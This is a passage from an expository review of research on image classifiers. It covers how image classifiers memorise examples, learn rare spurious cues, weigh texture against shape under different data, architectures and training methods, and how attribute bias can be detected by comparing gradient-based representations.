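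Memorisation also happens before the network's last layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the representation from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer, just 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25. Leaving an image out at that stage made little difference because the earlier layers had already learned from it. Researchers disagree about where in the network memorisation occurs. According to *FairDropout* (2025), early studies found it mainly in the later layers, while more recent work found that it can occur at any depth.

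### Labels with no pattern behind them

A network can memorise far more than a few odd pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, where chance is 10%. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Because random labels have no general relationship to the images, the networks could only have fitted them using features of the particular training sample.

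Networks learn real data differently from random noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small networks from 100 different starting points for one pass through the data. With real data, the networks consistently got some examples right and others wrong. When the pictures were random noise, how often the networks got each example right varied about as much as chance would predict. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the rest. They also found that methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, can make random data harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data.

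This doesn't show that networks can do without memorisation, because, as Feldman and Zhang point out, the restrained networks still fitted the real training data almost perfectly. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even networks trained on random labels learn properties of the images, rather than only memorising each one, and that this can speed or hinder later training on other labels. Researchers are still discussing why networks with so much freedom generalise well, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

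### Whether memorising exceptions helps or harms

Feldman argues that a network has to memorise some examples to handle rare cases. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) that memorising does damage when the training set also contains a spurious feature. A network can use the background to classify most cows and camels, then memorise the few that appear on the other animal's usual background. Its training loss is then close to zero, which leaves almost no training signal for learning what a cow looks like.

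Bayat and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model. Each example had a core feature that reliably indicated the class, a spurious feature that was five times larger but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. Without the random numbers, the model learned the spurious feature first. It still misclassified the examples where that feature disagreed with the label, so it shifted to the core feature and then did well on new examples. With the random numbers, the model used them to fit those exceptions and kept relying on the spurious feature. Bayat and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, including a large enough spurious feature, such a model's answers on new examples almost always follow the spurious feature.

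They conclude that spurious correlations do not always cause poor generalisation by themselves, but do so when combined with memorisation. This conclusion holds only if the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. In the earlier cow example, the background was the more reliable cue, so even an ideal classifier that memorised nothing would rely on it.

Bayat and colleagues also designed a training method that gives a picture more weight in the loss if networks that weren't trained on it get it wrong. The method raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 66.4% to 88.1% without using any background labels. An earlier method that also relies on mistakes on unseen pictures reached 88.1% too, so the result shows that such mistakes are useful but does little to establish whether memorisation caused the original failure.

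*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the memorised exceptions inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers disabled one to three channels (filters in the convolutional layers), choosing those to which the loss on a group was most sensitive. Accuracy on training pictures changed by at most 2.15 points for birds on their usual background, but by up to 11.96 points for birds on the wrong one. Accuracy on test pictures of birds on the wrong background stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the channels held something specific to the training pictures. If the exceptions were only closer to the boundary between the classes, so that any damage changed more of their predicted labels, accuracy on the test pictures would probably have changed too.

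Memorisation seems to play a smaller role in the poor results on exceptions than You et al. suggest when they describe it as a key cause. Their network correctly labelled 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing, and 69.6% of waterbirds on land in training and 57.0% in testing. Memorisation can account for these gaps of about 12 points, but not for why the network got so many exceptions wrong in training, when it labelled more than 97% of the other birds correctly.

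Preventing memorisation is not a safe remedy either. Feldman and Zhang warn that it will hurt under-represented subtypes most, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment a heavy penalty on large weights greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. The linear model improved when it could not memorise because it kept training until it got every example right, so it could fit the exceptions only by using the core feature. Under a heavy penalty, the network can instead leave the exceptions misclassified.

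Whether a network should memorise an exception also depends on how much the exception shares with the rest of its class. A gull in a forest has the same bill and wings as a gull at sea, so a network that memorises the picture fails to use evidence that would help with other birds. A lone ocelot labelled "tiger cat" has much less in common with striped house cats, so a network may have no better option than to memorise it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further, arguing that memorising can help a network handle new combinations of rare features. *FairDropout* tries to control memorisation by tying it to particular neurons, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses it as a guide for removing bias from the data.

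### A handful of marked pictures

A few pictures can create an association of their own, as well as be exceptions to a common one. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites a face classifier whose training set had a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

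To study the effect, they added artificial patterns to a few training images of one class. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. There were seven patterns:

- three small marks of increasing strength, such as a yellow square in the top-left corner;
- three patterns of random noise over the whole picture, in which each pixel had a fixed value between 0 and 0.25, 0.5 or 1;
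- a pattern that resembled the digit one, for use on pictures of zeros.

The number of marked images ranged from none to 5,000, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. For each setting they trained five networks from different random seeds and computed a *spurious score*. This is the share of test images x for which

f(x with the pattern) − f(x) > ε

where f is the probability that the network gives to the marked class. The threshold ε was one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1, so a test image counted only if the pattern raised the probability by more than ten percentage points.

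With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of marked images went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both classes tested on each. In some cases, one marked image out of 60,000 was enough. The comparison with networks trained on no marked images matters because a strong pattern can disturb a network that has never seen it. These results strongly support the view that the evidence a classifier learns depends on its training set, since marking three images changed that evidence by more than retraining from new random weights would explain.

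Weaker patterns generally had less effect. The correlation between a pattern's strength and its average score ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 across datasets, although each figure is based on only seven patterns. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easier to extract. The strongest noise is an extreme case. It adds an average of 0.5 to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and caps the results at 1, which washes out much of the object and leaves the network with little other evidence.

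Ordinary testing would not reveal the association, because accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images of the other classes, accuracy began to fall further once around 10 to 100 training images were marked.

A network can also learn such an association from an image it hasn't memorised in Feldman's sense. If the network would have recognised a marked aeroplane without training on that image, the image's memorisation score is near zero, but the network may still learn the mark from it. Yang and colleagues call this partial memorisation.

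#### Natural contexts

They repeated the test with natural features from NICO++, a set of photographs each labelled with one of 60 objects and one of six contexts, such as autumn, grass or water. In each trial they removed every training picture with a certain context except a few that all showed the same object. For example, the only autumn pictures left might be of aeroplanes. They then trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and counted how many autumn pictures of other objects it labelled "aeroplane".

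Ten such pictures had a statistically significant effect in five of the nine trials. This shows that rare natural features can become evidence, but not that they usually do. Statistical significance also does not measure how many labels changed. In these trials, the context always appeared with the same object, whereas a rare context in an ordinary collection may appear with several.

#### A linear model and its remedies

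Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model trained with squared error. A fraction γ of the target class carries the pattern, and s is the pattern's squared strength divided by the sum of the random variation in the same pixels and any penalty on large weights. When γ is small, their equations imply that adding the pattern to an image raises the model's output by about

C · γs / (2 + γs)

where C depends on how clearly the object itself indicates the class. (The formula they print has the pattern's strength in some places where the derivation requires the object's.) If s is 500, the effect reaches half its maximum when only 0.4% of the class carries the pattern. If s is 10, this takes about 20%.

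The paper calls the steep rise near zero a *phase transition*, but the curve is smooth. The effect grows in proportion to γ at first and then levels off. The paper explicitly does not claim that the analysis extends to neural networks.

The formula suggests two remedies, because adding random noise to the inputs and penalising large weights both reduce s. Both can also raise C, however, so the benefit isn't guaranteed. In tests on real networks, each method lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy when Yang and colleagues set its strength properly. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, helped only by reducing accuracy. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples did not work, and no method removed the association completely. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also finds, in theory, that the strength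 of the weight penalty affects how much of a spurious correlation a model learns.

A weight penalty helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where a few pictures created the false association, but hurt in Waterbirds, where a few pictures contradicted it. The penalty probably had both effects because it suppresses whatever a network learns from only a few pictures.

### Rare but reliable

A rare cue can matter because its weight as evidence depends on how reliably it indicates a class rather than on its frequency. The mark appears in only three of the 50,000 training images, but all three belong to the same class, so the log-likelihood ratio computed directly from these counts is infinite.

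A sensible learner would be more cautious after three sightings. One way to express this is to start with a prior worth a certain number of imaginary images, divided among the classes at their usual rates. With ten equal classes, the base rate is 10%. If the prior is worth m images and the learner has seen the cue k times, always with the same class, the estimated chance of that class is

(k + 0.1m) / (k + m)

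Three sightings and a prior worth one image give 3.1/4, or 77.5%. With a prior worth ten images they give 4/13, or 31%.

| Sightings, all in one class | Share of 50,000 images | Prior worth 1 image | Prior worth 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 55% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 77.5% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 92% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 99% | 92% |

After three sightings, even the more cautious learner would raise its estimate by more than ten percentage points, enough to pass Yang and colleagues' threshold if the picture contained no other evidence. Most pictures do contain other evidence, however. Suppose the object in a picture gives the marked class a probability of only 0.1%. With a prior worth one image, three sightings multiply the odds by 31, which raises the probability to about 3%, too small a rise to pass the threshold. A high spurious score on clear pictures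 would therefore mean that a network gives the mark more weight than this calculation supports, or that the mark has hidden the object.

These figures show that the weight of evidence isn't proportional to the cue's frequency. Going from 3 sightings to 300 makes the cue 100 times as common, but with a prior equivalent to one image, its weight of evidence rises only from 3.43 to 8.01. Evidence could still be proportional to reliability, with some adjustment for the number of sightings. The spurious score can't be used to test this, because it could jump even if the log odds rose smoothly, as could accuracy on conflicting pictures.

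### The sample or its source

The marked images also suggest that evidence follows the training set itself rather than the distribution behind it. Nothing in the source of CIFAR-10 connects noise patterns with aeroplanes, but the networks learned that association from the altered sample, just as they learned random labels.

Chance alone can create such associations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by distorted sampling, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a link between the moon's phase and air pollution that arises from sampling error. In a set with ten equal classes, a feature that is unrelated to the class and occurs in three pictures has a one in 100 chance of falling in a single class all three times. A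 feature that occurs in only one picture always matches a single class perfectly within the sample. A large collection of photographs must contain many such coincidences, but a network won't learn every one, since many are faint and the object often makes them unnecessary.

A random sample closely matches its source in how often common features appear. If half of all dog photographs show grass, the share in a random sample of 5,000 will typically be within about a percentage point of 50%, and a network trained on a second sample would learn almost the same thing about grass. Rare features can vary much more from sample to sample. If 10,000 unrelated features each occurred in three pictures, about 100 of them would, by chance, have all three pictures in the same class, and a second sample from the same source would give a largely different 100.

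## What the architecture and the training method decide

Two networks can learn from the same pictures and still rely on different evidence. Suppose every dog in a training set has a dog's outline and fur, and every cat has a cat's outline and fur. Shape and texture then predict the label equally well, and the pictures don't determine how much a network relies on each.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows what can settle the matter instead. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The shape input equals y, and the texture input equals 2y because texture gives a stronger signal. The log odds of "dog" over "cat" are

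z = w₁·y + w₂·2y = (w₁ + 2w₂)·y

The training loss depends only on the total w₁ + 2w₂, so every way of splitting that total fits the pictures equally well. Plain gradient descent from zero adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, which keeps w₂ twice as large as w₁, and texture then supplies four fifths of the score. Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight, would keep the two weights equal, and texture would supply two thirds. (The linear networks discussed earlier showed no preference for the more available feature because their features sometimes disagreed, so the data did determine the weights.)

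Real photographs are less tidy, but researchers have argued since 2018 over a similar question, whether CNNs recognise objects by texture or by shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, all of which four well-known CNNs had classified correctly. People and networks then chose among 16 categories.

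The score, called *shape bias*, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

When an image combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, people followed the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either one. All four networks followed the texture more often than the shape. AlexNet followed the shape in 42.9% of these decisions, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%.

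One possible reason is that texture is nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A version of ResNet-50 that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and can't relate distant patches to each other, has the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 does so for 92.9%.

To remove this evidence, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The restricted network's score fell to 10.0% on the new pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet's pictures, not the network's design.

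The experiment is strong evidence that the cues a network learns depend on its training set, because the architecture stayed the same. But texture no longer predicted the label in the repainted pictures, so the network could hardly rely on it. The experiment shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to use shape, but not why it relies on texture when both cues predict the label.

### Crops, blur and noise

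Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder for a CNN to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of many copies of a small letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. They trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

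The researchers then tested *augmentation*, which alters training pictures at random so that a network rarely sees the same version twice. Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A small piece of a dog usually contains fur but not the dog's outline. When the researchers used the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and it also rose in three other CNNs.

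Other alterations make texture less reliable. Starting again from 19.5%, ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 36.1% when colour distortion, blur and noise were added to the training pictures, and to 48.7% when the crops also had to cover at least 64% of the picture. Applying the distortions to three quarters of the pictures instead of half raised it to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. The network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

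The shape bias rose both because the network classified more of the conflict pictures by shape (38.3%, up from 11.7%) and because it classified fewer by texture (23.3%, down from 48.4%). *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) makes a related case for changing what a network sees during training, using models trained on three image collections.

A network that prefers texture may still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and it named the shape in 77.9% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. AlexNet itself named the shape in only 19.3%. Much of the information about shape was therefore present in that layer but had little effect on the output.

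### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. They have three objections to the way the conflict test works:

- The repainted surfaces carry colour and pieces of shape as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may rest on any of them.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs add up evidence across the whole picture, so the texture's class gets a larger signal.
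- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They add that a cue can win a conflict because it is salient, even if the network relies on it less in ordinary pictures.

Work by other researchers supports the first two objections. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background of the test images raised shape bias consistently and substantially across 86 networks. The increase for ordinary networks was as large as the one that training on repainted pictures produces in the original test, so part of the improvement from that training may come from learning to ignore a patterned background.

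*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supposed textures contain traces of outlines and that one cue often hides the other. When 88 people were asked to identify the cues, they scored 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. People may therefore favour shape partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

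Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias score. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Their own test measures recognition of each cue separately, on classes chosen because one cue identifies them clearly. On that test, ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised an average of 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. These figures don't show which cue the networks rely on more in ordinary photographs, because the shapes and textures come from different classes.

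### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles. A six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, such as the form of an eye or a wheel. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps edges. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

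The study tested twenty people and twelve networks on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the second was trained for longer and with heavier augmentation, following a modern recipe. CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with text.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
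|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and that the conflict test wrongly counted this as texture. With the modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. Some newer networks still have it, such as EfficientNet, which kept 24%.

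The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable than it looks, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of a picture's texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of its shape. A network that relied equally on both would lose more from the shuffling. Comparisons down a column are more reliable, because people and networks saw the same altered pictures.

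Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. As a control, the researchers drew the edges of shuffled tiles onto intact pictures. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these pictures and 7% on shuffled ones. The lines alone therefore caused about half the damage, although they also interrupt real outlines. The modern ResNet-50 scored 55% and 34%, so the lines caused about two thirds of its damage. Its training included augmentations that cut up pictures or erase pieces of them, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may help a network cope with shuffled tiles.

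The two sides also tested slightly different networks. The basic recipe used crops that covered at least 30% of each photograph, while the standard recipe behind the earlier results allowed crops as small as 8%. Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops make a network rely less on texture.

Some of the dispute is also about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a "bottle texture", whereas Burgert and colleagues would count a single bottle in it as local shape. Both sets of results fit the idea that an ordinary CNN depends more than people do on small pieces of a picture. The two groups disagree about whether the CNN mainly uses the surface pattern of those pieces or their form.

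The list of classes also seems to matter. Smoothing the texture left an average of 62% of the accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories. A network probably needs more information about the coat's texture when it has to tell one breed of dog from another. But the 16-category test also used mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, which may explain some of the difference. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 classes. Corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which all have distinctive repeating patterns, were among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape.

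### Photographs, medical images and land seen from above

If training data shape what a network relies on, networks trained on very different kinds of picture should differ. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three domains:

- ordinary photographs, from ImageNet and smaller collections that include flowers and pets;
- medical images, including tissue samples, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays;
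- remote sensing, meaning pictures of land taken from above, labelled with what the land contains.

All the networks had the same two augmentations, random crops and horizontal flips. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, the researchers rescaled each result:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten equally likely classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

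Networks trained on photographs lost the most performance when the tiles were shuffled. Smoothing the texture or removing the colour had little effect on those pretrained on ImageNet. In the medical datasets, removing colour caused the largest losses overall, which makes sense where stains or skin tones help with a diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Texture also mattered for tissue samples and blood cells. In remote sensing, smoothing the texture caused large losses on all five datasets, and removing colour caused smaller but notable ones. Shape mattered less than it did for photographs. Fields and residential areas have repeating patterns but no characteristic outline.

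The researchers repeated the comparison with other alterations, such as rotating tiles instead of shuffling them, and found much the same pattern outside the skin and blood datasets. One architecture ended up with three different profiles, which is good evidence against a fixed preference for texture and supports the view that the evidence a classifier learns depends on its training set.

The comparison between domains can't show which property of the data is responsible. The domains differ in their pictures, tasks and numbers of classes, and the training settings varied too. For instance, the medical networks were trained for 50 passes through their data, while networks trained from scratch on the smaller photograph collections were given 300. The same alteration may also be more severe in one domain than in another. A filter that leaves a dog recognisable could erase the rows of a crop,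 and the researchers measured the strength of their alterations only on ImageNet photographs.

The experiment also doesn't test whether networks rely on each cue in proportion to the evidence it provides, because nobody measured that evidence in each dataset. One way to estimate it would be to train new networks on pictures without texture. If they did almost as well as the networks trained on the original pictures, that would show that the earlier networks rely on texture more than the task requires.

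A smaller comparison holds the final dataset and task constant. When the remote-sensing networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, smoothing the texture or removing the colour did up to 20% less damage than it did without those weights, and shuffling the tiles did up to 7% more. The networks still relied partly on cues that suited photographs. A network can therefore rely on cues it learned from images in an earlier stage of training, even if those images are not in its final training set.

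### The case for the architecture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. A CNN's filters respond to small areas, and its pooling layers discard the exact positions of the features those filters detect, so the network loses the spatial relations that make up an overall shape. In Kayyam's view, augmentation can change a network's answers but not this mechanism, and the bias returns when the pictures change. Kayyam also objects that the suppression test leaves traces of the cue it is meant to remove.

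Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 pictures in which every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either cue was enough to identify the class. The networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed, but when the test pictures swapped the textures, the networks classified them by texture instead of shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

Shape and texture predicted the label equally well in this experiment, but the result doesn't establish that convolution causes the preference for texture. One of the networks was a multilayer perceptron, which has neither small filters nor pooling, and it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam notes that in such a network, reliance on texture has to come from the data. Texture may have been more available because it filled the whole object, while shape was visible only at the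 edge. The texture-only pictures were also textured from corner to corner, so texture covered a larger area in them than in the training pictures.

Changing the network can still affect what a classifier relies on, even when the training data stay the same. When Kayyam forced most of a CNN's activations to be zero, the CNN relied more on shape. The benefit did not extend to textured versions of two standard datasets, handwritten digits and clothing. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Girija (2026) added a branch that penalises a ResNet-50 for extracting texture. The network's texture bias fell from 55.11% to 29.73%, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.90 percentage points.

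Such improvements need repeated runs to be convincing. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues, 2022) used formal significance tests to compare published methods for reducing reliance on texture and style. Some of the methods had no significant effect, and training with some was considerably unstable.

### One architecture, three ways of training

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods while holding the architecture constant. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It can work with any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete a patch without replacing it. The need to choose a replacement was the weak point of patch-by-patch methods for CNNs.

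The network in this study, ViT-B/16, divides a picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers deleted one patch k at a time and recorded its influence, Δₖ, which is how far the network's probability for the correct class fell. They then used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures to compute

M = (largest Δₖ outside the box) / (largest Δₖ inside the box)

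If M is above 1, the most influential patch lies outside the object's box. A second measure uses the average influence outside and inside the box instead of the largest.

One network was trained with labels in the usual way, and the other two were first trained without labels, using DINO and MAE (masked autoencoder). DINO trains a network to match the output of a second copy of itself, and MAE trains a network to reconstruct missing parts of pictures. On 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average M was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The second measure gave the same order. On pictures that at least one network got wrong, M was higher for all three, and the differences between them were smaller.

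DINO's low score suggests that the training method can greatly change how much a network uses an object's surroundings. But the comparison includes only one network per method, and the methods also differ in their augmentations and other settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning without labels.

Among correctly classified pictures, ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars were the three highest-scoring classes for all three networks. Wagner and colleagues had already found that CNNs used players as evidence for ping-pong balls and pucks. The training method thus changed how much the networks relied on surroundings overall, while ImageNet's pictures seem to have determined the classes for which this reliance was greatest.

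The scores need careful reading because influence outside the box isn't always spurious. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, and some boxes miss part of the object. Deleting one patch at a time can also underestimate the influence of a background that covers many patches, because if a hundred patches show grass, deleting one removes very little of the evidence. Kang and colleagues add that nobody has checked the scores against known spurious features, because labels for those features are rarely available at scale.

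### How much to credit to the data

Shape bias is a flawed measure, but it is the only one here that researchers have tracked while separately changing the pictures, the augmentation, the training task and the architecture. The table shows its value for ResNet-50 before and after each change.

| Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint every training picture | 22% | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
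| Use larger crops, distortions and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% | Hermann and colleagues |
| Learn features without labels (four methods) | 21.9% | 14.4% to 37.0% | Hermann and colleagues |
| Replace convolution with local attention | 23.2% | 20.2% | Hermann and colleagues |

The 37.0% in the third row comes from a method that uses heavy augmentation. A network trained with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so the training task doesn't explain that increase.

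On these figures, the images a network is trained on matter more than its architecture or its task, as Hermann and colleagues also concluded. But the size of each effect depends on how drastic the change was, so the figures don't establish a fixed share for the data. Repainting a million photographs is an extreme change, while replacing convolution with local attention is a fairly mild one. Differences between CNN designs can be larger, as the range from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet suggests.

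The answer also depends on what "training set" means. Augmentation alters the pictures the network receives but leaves the stored collection unchanged. Most of the rise from 19.5% to 62.2% is probably due to the data if the training set is the pictures the network receives, but all of it is due to the training method if the training set is the stored collection. The second meaning is the relevant one for inferring a collection's contents from a network. The stored collection determines which cues can identify a class and how reliably, but when several cues would work, the training method strongly influences which one the network uses. Knowing only that a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet is therefore not enough to predict whether it would usually classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat or as an elephant.

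## Detecting bias by comparing how attributes are represented

A training set does not determine which cues a network will rely on, so finding out requires examining the network itself. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues warned that test images are little help if they share the training set's bias, and proposed a method that needs no test images. It applies to networks that estimate many attributes of one picture, such as "smiling" and "black hair" for a face. Those two attributes are unrelated, so a network should infer them from different parts of the picture. If it uses the same parts for both, it has probably learned an association between them from its training set.

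### From scores to cosines

The network gives each attribute i a score Yᵢ, which is positive when it judges the attribute to be present. For any single image, one can write that score as a linear function of the activations x in a chosen layer:

Yᵢ = gᵢ · x + bᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes for a small change in each activation, and bᵢ is whatever remains. The calculation used to train a network also gives gᵢ.

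Most activations contribute little to any one attribute, so the method keeps only a few. It looks for a mask mᵢ, a list of zeros and ones that is the same for every image, that minimises

average over images of [ (mᵢ ∘ gᵢ) · x + bᵢ − Yᵢ ]² + λ × (number of ones in mᵢ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term grows when the shortened sum departs from the network's real score, and the second charges a price λ for every activation kept. What survives, vᵢ = mᵢ ∘ gᵢ, is the attribute's weight vector for that image. The relationship between two attributes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

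cos(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

It is 1 if the same activations raise both scores in the same proportions, −1 if whatever raises one score lowers the other, and 0 if the two scores have no weights in common.

An invented example with three activations, for the mouth, the eyes and the hair, shows how a biased training set might change a network's weights. A sound network might have the weights (3, 1, 0) for "smiling" and (0, 1, 3) for "black hair", and the cosine between these two vectors is 1/10. If smiles and black hair both tended to appear with a certain kind of eyes in the training set, the weights might become (1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1), and the cosine would rise to 9/10.

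Zhang and colleagues took the activations from AlexNet's first convolutional layer. That layer detects little more than edges, but its finer grid locates the evidence more precisely. The edges that indicate black hair should at least be in different places from those that indicate a smile.

### Comparing the cosines with what people expect

Each training image gives one cosine for a pair of attributes, and the cosines from all images that show at least one of the two attributes form a distribution Q. To judge whether Q is unusual, the researchers used common sense to label how the attributes in each pair are related. In CelebA they labelled 597 of the 780 possible pairs: 549 as not related, 21 as probably negative, 18 as probably positive and 9 as definitely negative, such as black hair and blond hair. For each kind of relationship they then assumed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution P,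 and took its mean and variance from the network's own cosines for all the pairs with that label. If a pair is biased, its Q should differ from the P for its label.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from P. It is the average, over values drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's density divided by Q's. When both distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, it reduces to

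KL = (μ_P − μ_Q)² / 2σ²

Suppose people call two attributes unrelated, so the expected mean is 0, but the network's mean is 0.4. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the divergence is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.0. If the network's mean were 0.2, the divergence would be only 0.5, because it grows with the square of the difference between the means.

The divergence also depends on spread. If Q had the expected mean but half the expected standard deviation, 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would be 0.81. A high value alone therefore doesn't prove that a relationship is wrong. An attribute's overall score is the average divergence over all its labelled pairs.

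### Blind spots and failure modes

When a pair has a high divergence, Zhang and colleagues use the mean cosine to classify the fault. A *blind spot* is a relationship that people expect but the network has not learned. Its mean cosine is within 0.2 of zero but more than 0.2 from the expected value, for example 0.05 where 0.4 was expected. A *failure mode* is a relationship that the network has learned but should not have. Its mean cosine is more than 0.2 from both zero and the expected value, for example 0.45 where 0 was expected.

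A failure mode also predicts which images will cause errors. If the network wrongly treats two attributes as going together, it should have trouble with images that show one without the other. Of the two such combinations, the method picks the one with fewer training images.

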